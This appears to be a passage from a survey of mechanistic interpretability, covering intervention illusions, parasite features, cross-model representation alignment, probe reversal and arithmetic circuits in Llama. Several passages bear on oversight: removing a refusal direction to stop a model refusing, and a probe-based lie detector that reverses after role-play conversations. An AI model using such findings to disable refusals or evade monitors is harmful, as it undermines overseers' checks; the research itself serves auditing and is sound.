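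Makelov and colleagues proposed a test that removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeats the swap with what remains. If the effect is much smaller, they count the original result as an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. What remains of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the effect of the only neuron that carries the signal would count as an illusion.

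The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6, so the genuine direction looks worse than the illusory one. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1. Both directions then give 5, because the output is a single number that depends on only one direction in activation space, and both remaining parts point along it. Wu and colleagues thought the rescaling would instead make the genuine direction look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test fails to pick out the genuine direction in this network.

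The deeper disagreement is about what to count as part of the network's computation. If we describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference, each of these equals x, and the output becomes

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x.

On this description, the network contains three copies of x, two of which cancel, and the swap changes only the first copy. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover. It is also a small example of non-uniqueness, because "copy x" fits the network in more than one place.

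Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers of a real model contain copies that cancel perfectly. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the same algebra produces a cancelling pair wherever one direction varies but has no effect and another has an effect but doesn't vary. Such a pair may be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

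Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the blocks of neurons had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0.0% to 4.2%, although the model solved 91.6% of the problems. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A swap can reduce this preference considerably without changing the answer. Anyone who required a high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected these directions.

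### Divergent activations

The toy network can't produce the activation (3, 2, 1) without intervention, because every input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x). *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Grant and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent. The change from 1 to 3 in the first neuron is harmless, because the output doesn't depend on that neuron. Grant and colleagues call the change from 0 to 2 in the second neuron pernicious, because it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

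This suggests comparing activations after a swap with those the network produces by itself. A large difference is a warning sign, although it may be harmless. Finding no difference is not conclusive either, because a swap can use a pathway that is active for other inputs, and may then produce an activation that the network often reaches, but not from this input.

### Parasite features

Suppose a language model's activation has two numbers. The first marks the gender of the subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and has no effect on the verb. The second controls the verb, which is plural if this number is above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −0.4) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.4), so both correctly get a singular verb.

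We now swap along the 45-degree direction, (1, 1)/√2, from "the woman" into "the man". The two activations differ by 2/√2 along it, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base:

(−1, −0.4) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.6).

The second number is now above 0, and the model writes "the man are". A swap in the opposite direction gives (0, −1.4), which keeps the verb singular. Gender seems to control the verb, with feminine making it plural and masculine making it singular. But the effect appears only when the map links the two numbers. Swapping only the first doesn't change the verb, and swapping only the second does nothing because it is −0.4 in both activations.

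Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe as a special case, because a parasite feature doesn't need a disconnected or dormant direction. The model in this example may need gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the second number whenever it writes a verb.

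A rotation can link the two directions only to a limited extent. If we swap along a direction at angle θ, the second number rises by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is never more than 1. If both subjects had −3 as their second number instead of −0.4, no rotation could make the verb plural. Other linear maps don't have this limit, because they can read from one direction and write to another. A swap of one coordinate then has the form

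h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction it reads, w is the direction it writes and r · w = 1. For a rotation, r and w have to be the same. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), the swap reads only gender and turns (−1, −3) into (1, 1), which gives a plural verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite whenever one direction separates the inputs into two tight groups and another direction steers the output. Rotations can also create one under stricter conditions, including that the groups are far apart compared with the change needed to steer the output.

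Their proof also assumes that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes, although the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. The gender rule violates this assumption, because a normal model writes "the woman is". Under the rule, copying the supposed variable from one feminine subject to another should make the verb plural, but the verb stays singular. A full test of the algorithm would therefore catch this parasite. A parasite that imitates a sensible algorithm for a task the model can do would be harder to catch.

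### Carrying the one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasites in real models using a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, subject gender appeared to control the verb's number in sentences that weren't in the training set. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps raised the odds of the target verb form over the other form about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for plain rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold, so limiting the search to rotations wouldn't have prevented the problem.

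Unlike the claim that gender controls the number of a verb, the second case is a plausible claim from an established benchmark. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a one, and use that record when it adds the tens digits. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into the computation of 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with plain rotations. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find it.

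One of the two coordinates separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten. The model's own activations for both kinds of sum lay in a region where the swap had no effect on the answer. In a comparison case with real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

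If Llama used these coordinates to carry the one, removing them should damage its addition. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the chosen pair may matter slightly more than a random one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the model may have made up for the loss elsewhere, so the small drop doesn't prove that the coordinates are unused.

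In another experiment, researchers trained maps to link the same carry signal to a change in the answer of each amount from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible way of adding would change the answer by 3 because of a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama adds 10 when there is a carry. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form that these maps can't capture.

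An auditor who wants to know why a model refuses dangerous requests could make a similar mistake. Suppose the auditor finds coordinates that seem to hold "this request is dangerous", and swapping them makes the model refuse or comply. The map that produces these coordinates may have linked a direction for the topic of chemistry with a separate direction for refusal. The auditor could then control refusals but would be wrong about what normally causes them.

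### What each safeguard rules out

Researchers have several ways to check a successful swap, and each catches a different kind of mistake.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps or rotations | Large lookup tables and maps that do complex calculations themselves | Illusions and parasites |
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | Success that needs only the information any random network preserves | Parasites that use directions learned for other purposes |
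| Test on new kinds of input | Maps that have memorised particular inputs | Parasites, and flexible maps that have learned the task |
| Remove the coordinates | Claims that the network depends on them | Parasites whose output direction the network needs |
| Train the map to produce a nonsensical effect | Maps flexible enough to link almost anything | Parasites that the map can create only for some effects |

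Restricting the map is the easiest safeguard to apply, but it makes a low score hard to interpret, as when plain rotations failed to find the carry in Llama. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps in the Pythia experiments because the scores rose with the model's ability, but they can't justify this formally. The maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

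An untrained network is a good control for flexible maps. If a map scores 100% on both the trained and untrained versions of a model, the score is not evidence of what the model learned. The control is less useful against parasites, because an untrained copy of Llama probably has no direction that adds ten to a sum. The search would fail there, and that failure would make the result in the trained model look more convincing than it should.

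Testing on new inputs helped to separate trained from untrained Pythia models, but it doesn't expose parasites. In another experiment, on Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues linked the subject of a review to its sentiment, so that swapping between food and entertainment changed whether the model called the review positive or negative. They trained the map on words such as "movie" and "dinner" and tested it on words such as "concert" and "breakfast". The swaps still raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label by a factor of about 37. This is unsurprising, because the new food words lie on the same side of the food direction as the ones used in training.

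Removal tests can mislead in both directions. Removing coordinates that the network normally uses may have little effect if the network has a backup for them. Removing a parasite can have a large effect, as the two-number example shows. Setting the activation's component along the 45-degree direction to zero turns "the man" into (−0.3, 0.3) and "the woman" into (0.7, −0.7). This changes the coordinate that controls the verb, so the verb becomes plural after the masculine subject and stays singular after the feminine one. That result could be mistaken for further evidence that gender controls the verb.

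A more informative test separates what a swap reads from what it writes. If the variable is genuine, the direction that distinguishes the inputs should also affect the output by itself, as the plural direction does in ordinary agreement. In the gender example, swapping only the first number reveals the mistake. The test requires care in a real model, because the toy network's third neuron failed a version of it despite being genuine.

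Training a map to produce a nonsensical effect is similar to using a control task for a probe. The researcher keeps the model, layer and type of map the same and changes only the effect that the swap should have. If a map can be trained so that swapping the carry changes a sum by three as reliably as by ten, the method is too flexible to support a claim about carrying. If training works only for ten, the claim is stronger, though the failure for three may only mean that the model has no direction that produces that effect.

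## Is a variable encoded the same way in different networks and contexts?

Suppose an auditor finds a direction for "this request is dangerous" in one model, and it passes every check. The finding would be far more useful if other models encoded danger the same way and the direction kept its meaning throughout a conversation. Researchers have evidence on both points, but readers can easily misread it if they don't first define "the same".

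### Which changes of coordinates to ignore

As the toy encodings showed, whether two encodings count as the same depends on which changes of coordinates we ignore. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representation is incomplete until it states which of these changes leave it unchanged. The table shows three common choices of which changes to ignore. Each row also ignores the changes in the rows above it.

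| Changes to ignore | What a claim can still be about |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths and distances |
| Scaling everything by the same factor | Angles, and which points are nearest to each other |
| Stretching or slanting the axes | Whether points lie on a line, and how many dimensions a subspace has |

A claim that ignores more changes can cover more networks, but it has fewer properties left to describe.

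A well-known 2024 experiment on refusal mixes these choices. Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In separate tests, they added the resulting vector to activations at its full length to make the model refuse, and removed each activation's component along the vector to stop it refusing. If the vector were (3, 4), adding it would move every activation by 5 units, and adding (6, 8) instead would move it by 10. Removing the component along either vector would have the same effect, because removal depends only on the vector's direction.

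Both tests worked, and Arditi and colleagues took them as evidence of a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that this combined conclusion is stronger than either test supports, because one test shifts activations by a certain length and the other concerns a line with no particular length. This objection seems fairly minor within one model, but it matters more when comparing two, because a shift of length 5 is relatively small in a network whose activations are ten times as large.

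Comparing a probe with a vector that changes a variable causes a similar problem, because the two belong to different versions of the linear hypothesis. Suppose both are (1, 1), so the angle between them is zero. If we double the first number in every activation and halve the weights that read it, the network's output stays the same. But to work as before, the change vector has to become (2, 1) and the probe (½, 1), which are 37 degrees apart.

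Angles between the vectors that attention heads compare can have no fixed meaning. Dot products between a vector called the query and others called keys determine where a head copies from. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. If we multiply the second number of every key by 10 and divide the second number of every query by 10, all the dot products stay the same, so the head behaves identically. But the keys are now (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are 84 degrees apart. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. Fewer changes of coordinates then preserve the head's behavior, but Yao and colleagues show that enough remain to alter the angles. The cosine similarity of almost 1 that researchers measured between line widths and character counts inside Claude's attention heads therefore also depends on the choice of coordinates, though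 the dot products that determine where those heads attend do not.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles found in one trained network are real features of that network. They say that any broader claim requires showing that the angles recur when the network is trained again.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1, because counting restarts after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, separately trained small transformers to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles, as on a clock, but they did not all use the circles in the same way.

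Earlier researchers had found networks that add the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 on the clock. Because a network stores each angle as coordinates (its cosine and sine), it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm.

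The newly discovered pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the points that represent the two numbers. The point for 10 is (0.50, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre along the same line. Every answer has its own line, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, but no multiplication.

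If w is the angle of one step, the two algorithms give each possible answer c the following scores, and the network picks the answer with the highest score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

| Sum | Clock, right answer | Clock, best wrong answer | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
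| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

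Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Networks with ordinary attention, which can multiply, tended to learn the clock algorithm, and networks with attention fixed at a constant tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

A formula can explain much of the variance in a network's scores even when the network uses the other algorithm. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula explained 75%, so a researcher who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, each formula explains 81% of the variance produced by the other. This figure follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula. The factor's average is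 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ ½ ≈ 0.81. A better test is whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, as it does only in the pizza formula.

### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the values that enter the neurons after attention. In both networks, these values formed the filled disc that results from adding the two numbers' points, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The clock algorithm predicts an unfilled circle at this stage. The two designs also gave very similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks.

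A third design, which takes the two numbers side by side as input, produced a doughnut shape in four dimensions. Adding the doughnut's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks use one family of shapes.

This is good evidence that the supposed clock network does not add angles before its neurons act, but weaker evidence that the two networks are alike from start to finish. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, using a scale from 0 to 1 where low values mean heavy dependence. Their pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their clock network 0.85.

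*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network are similar at a more abstract level, because both combine several partial clues, roughly as in the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 must be 10. In one pizza network, a group of neurons that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers about four above and below it. Other groups have different spacings, and all the groups together determine a single answer.

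So whether two networks add in the same way depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract plan may be enough to recognise what an unfamiliar network is doing. But an auditor looking for likely mistakes would also need details that the plan leaves out, such as the fact that one network is least certain about numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

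In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the much broader claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and text are the shadows, and models supposedly recover the world that casts them. The main evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more its arrangement of captions resembled vision models' arrangement of the matching pictures.

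A vision model and a language model do not share coordinates, so researchers compare how each model relates the same items to one another. One measure finds each picture's ten nearest pictures and its caption's ten nearest captions, then counts how many of these neighbours match. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in the evidence that larger models converge. CKA gives higher scores to activations with more dimensions, even if they are unrelated random numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even if they didn't.

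To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled items produced. With 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

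*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models' trees share. This agreement survived the shuffling test and generally rose with the models' ability. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to match as well weakened the agreement and flattened the rise.

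The new measure still partly reflects local structure, because a minimum spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The test of distances is also very demanding at its strictest setting, where a shared link loses nearly two-thirds of its weight if its length differs by 0.01%. In both papers, though, models agree more on which things are alike than on how alike they are. An auditor could therefore probably use one model's list of the requests most similar to a known dangerous one to predict another model's list. A threshold for danger would be less likely to transfer between models, because it depends on distances.

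Some researchers also object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that an underlying reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Yao and colleagues say that nobody can judge whether the hypothesis is true until it states which differences between representations to ignore. If we ignore all reversible linear changes, and each model has at least as many dimensions as there are test items, almost any two models will match perfectly. If we ignore only rotations and shifts, models of different sizes will almost never match.

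*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of the claim for models that learn from pairs of inputs showing the same thing. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and their training pairs connect the same states of that world, then models trained on each kind solve the same mathematical problem in different coordinates, and their solutions differ only by a rotation. Photographs and captions meet this condition only loosely, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. The theorem also doesn't establish why today's models agree. They all learn from pictures and text that people chose to make, so their similarities may reflect how people record the world rather than the world itself.

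### Translating between models

The theorem about natural latents says when a translation between two models' variables must exist, but not how to find it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found translations for text embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce to summarise a whole text. Their method, vec2vec, doesn't need any text that both models have processed. It learns to convert each model's vectors into a shared space and out again, under three main requirements:

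1. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
2. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original.
3. Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

In the main test, the translator had to match each vector to the right one among 8,192. For 14 of the 20 ordered pairs of models, the translated vectors matched correctly between 82% and 100% of the time, while the untranslated vectors almost never did. The other six pairs provide little evidence about the method, because their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. All six involve models built on the same earlier model, BERT.

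The translators, trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, did much worse on medical records. The score for one pair of models fell from 99% to 60%, and for another from 84% to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair and kept the best result. Still, someone who had only the vectors of private emails could use the translations to learn the emails' topics. So models of this one kind share a structure that people can find, at least for text like the training data.

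In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) carried interventions from one language model to another. They used the Jacobian lens, described earlier, to give each word a vector that makes a model more likely to write it. They fitted a rotation between the two models' vectors using 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors translated with the best linear map they could fit, which can also stretch and slant the space.

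The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text. They rotated it into a model that also processes images and added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog. The second model's answer was that the picture showed an elephant. Rotated word vectors also worked in image classifiers that had never been trained on text, raising the corresponding object's score above almost all others.

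Models can agree a good deal overall without their agreement continuing to rise as they grow, so these results conflict less with the criticisms of the Platonic hypothesis than they may seem to. Among 23 language models, the average CKA between the arrangements of word vectors in late layers was 0.78, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for width and compared layers at matching depths instead of searching for the best pair. They found that agreement stopped rising at about a billion parameters.

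Their rotations also provide some of the evidence that Yao and colleagues ask for. Two networks could produce the same outputs with different angles, yet the angles are similar across five families of language models. A direction for danger might carry over between networks in the same way, but danger is less clearly defined than the single words in these tests.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

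A successful translation shows that two models arrange information similarly, but they may still process it differently, as the clock and pizza networks illustrate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposed a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

They first make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. A variant should use the same algorithm as the original. They then ask whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model, allowing for linear changes of coordinates, and ask the same about the second model. If the two models use the same algorithm, their own variants should be closer only about half the time. If s is the number of times this happens in n rounds of two comparisons,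 the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 if variants are closer exactly half the time and 0 if they always are.

To test this, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different designs and weights. Pairs of models from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs from different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting model, so the score also reflected how closely related the two algorithms were.

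They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of picking out a sentence's indirect object. Earlier studies had concluded that the two families solve it differently. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result holds up, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to the one with 2.8 billion.

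The second test is less convincing than the first, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training text and vocabulary, which could lower the score between them. To make the variants, researchers have to know which parts of a model the task doesn't need. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies, so the method still requires the slow work of analysing each model.

### When a direction changes its meaning

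In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for factual truth can reverse within one network. Differences in coordinates can't explain this change in meaning, because the same weights process every input.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and recorded its activations for both answers. A linear probe cleanly separated the true answers from the false ones. The researchers then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers. On new questions, the false answers now lay further towards the "true" side than the true ones.

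The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, which usually matches the true answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day instructions, so that it had to pick out true answers in both cases. They tested it on two prewritten conversations, which they gave to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it teaches the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

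The new probe still worked on basic science questions after both conversations, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

The direction may represent something other than truth, such as what the current speaker would say. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model play both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories, which don't ask the model to take on a role, had much less effect. Similarly, a probe for colour in the Othello model fails on white's turns if it was trained only on black's, but knowing whose turn it is recovers the colour. If the same is true here, a second variable for the speaker's role might recover the truth,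 but Lampinen and colleagues have not established how the reversal works.

The study covered only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The effect was somewhat weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters and nearly absent in one with 4 billion, so it may be more of a problem in larger models. Pushing activations along the same direction also sometimes had opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation.

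A lie detector based on such a probe could therefore fail in the conversations where it matters most, after a user has led the model to make false claims. Training on opposite-day examples didn't prevent this, so an auditor would need to test the detector on the kinds of long conversation it will be used in.

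## Does the network compute with the encoding that analysts see?

A network's activations can contain an obvious structure that the network doesn't use to get its answer. The circles that language models form for days and months are a good test case because they suggest a method of calculation. To find the month six months after August, a model could start at August's point and move halfway around the circle.

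### How Llama adds six months to August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times. The rival hypothesis was that, to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Both methods give the right answer, so the model's answers alone can't show which one it uses.

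The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the calculation happens. At the last position of the prompt, just before the block of neurons in layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the amount to add worked 93% to 99% of the time across the three tasks. Just after that block, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now swap the answer. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. A circle for the answer appeared reliably at that position only in layers 22 to 25. The familiar circles were at an earlier position, where the prompt names the day or month.

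The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of months. In a further test, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into plain addition prompts such as "a+b=". The model then wrote the sum that the addition hypothesis predicts in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100 (such as 114 instead of 14). It gave different answers for 9 and 21, and it never wrote a month. Conversely, copying activations from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for each calendar task, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap.

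These results are stronger evidence than a high score on one task because the alignment map could not have been fitted to the predicted effects. The researchers learned the coordinates for each task separately and never trained them on swaps between tasks.

Llama does the addition with circles whose periods follow the decimal system instead of the calendar. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360n/T degrees. Probes trained on plain sums found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same probes found circles in the calendar questions. Using several periods makes the answer more precise, because 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Moving activations around these circles changed the model's answers as predicted on average. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times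 their normal size, and the method largely failed on some prompts.

The best evidence that the model depends on this mechanism comes from removing neurons. The researchers selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of the block) whose outputs overlapped most with the coordinates for the sum. The table shows accuracy with these neurons set to zero, and with all the others in the block set to zero instead.

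| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only those 28 in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

By contrast, removing the supposed carry coordinates from the same model had barely affected its addition.

Llama's mistakes support the same conclusion. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was higher. If it were moving around a circle, crossing from December to January should be no harder. When the model gave the wrong month, copying its activations into a plain sum revealed the correct total 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

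The results for weekdays are less consistent. Some experiments worked best if Monday counted as 5, and others if Saturday counted as 0, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

Earlier experiments on the calendar circles fit this account. Engels and colleagues moved a day to another point on its circle, which would change the answer whether the model then rotated the day or converted it to a number and added to it. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the weekday curve at layer 28, after Llama has done the addition. The circles therefore carry information that the model uses, but the model doesn't do the addition on them. They may still help to convert 14 into February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

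### Important variables that barely show

The opposite problem occurs when a network relies on a variable that is almost invisible in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

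The network computes each answer from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before the output, so both variables have the same role from there on. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy variable explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations and the hard one only about 5%. A tenfold difference in variance means that the average activations for "yes" and "no" are about three times as far apart for the easy variable (√10 is 3.2). Larger output weights for the hard variable can make up for this difference.

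The network used its encodings of both answers. Adding the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" on one question could flip the network's answer to that question without affecting its answer to the other. Flipping the answer to the hard question took a much smaller change.

Many common methods treat variance as a sign of importance, so they can miss the hard variable. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters for the easy variable and no visible sign of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, while networks trained only on the hard question did not look especially similar to one another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement between different models' representations may come mostly from the easiest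 variables.

The same problem could affect autoencoders, because they learn by reducing squared error. The natural language autoencoders described earlier could reach their scores while leaving out several variables that each account for as little variance as the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the gap. Networks tend to learn easy variables first, and variables learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard variable in more ways than an easy one. For instance, a network can compute whether exactly one of two entries is 1 as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate values, which spread the variance over more directions. When the researchers trained on the hard question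 first and counted every pattern of the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared.

Transformers showed similar effects. In one trained on artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had more possible values. But one type of image network was an exception, favouring shape over colour even though colour was easier to learn.

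Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on variables that these same methods have already found. They can confirm that an easily found variable matters and never think to test one that is harder to find. In principle, a system could compute with variables that are all hidden from analysts. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate result is unreadable without the key. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why networks tend to use simpler formats.

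### Neurons driven by what is missing

A neuron's strongest activations can also give a misleading picture of what it does. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, March 2026) describes neurons that encode the absence of a concept, which it defines as neurons whose activation falls when the concept is added to an input.

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier computes max(0, s − p), where s is 1 if the picture has features of an Irish setter and p is 1 if it has a spaniel's snout. The neuron is active for setter features without a spaniel's snout. The pictures that activate it most will all show setters, and nothing in them will suggest that spaniels matter. Methods that highlight the important parts of these pictures also miss the snout's effect, because there is no snout to highlight. Weak activations don't reveal it either if we measure them after the nonlinear function,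 because a spaniel gives −1 before the function and a car gives 0, but both give 0 after it.

Hesse and colleagues propose two simple changes to the standard methods: searching for inputs that make the value before the nonlinear function as low as possible, and asking which parts of pictures from other classes count for or against "Irish setter". They tried both on a hand-built network that detects movement to the right unless there is also movement to the left. The standard methods revealed only that the network detects rightward movement, while the modified ones also revealed that leftward movement prevents this.

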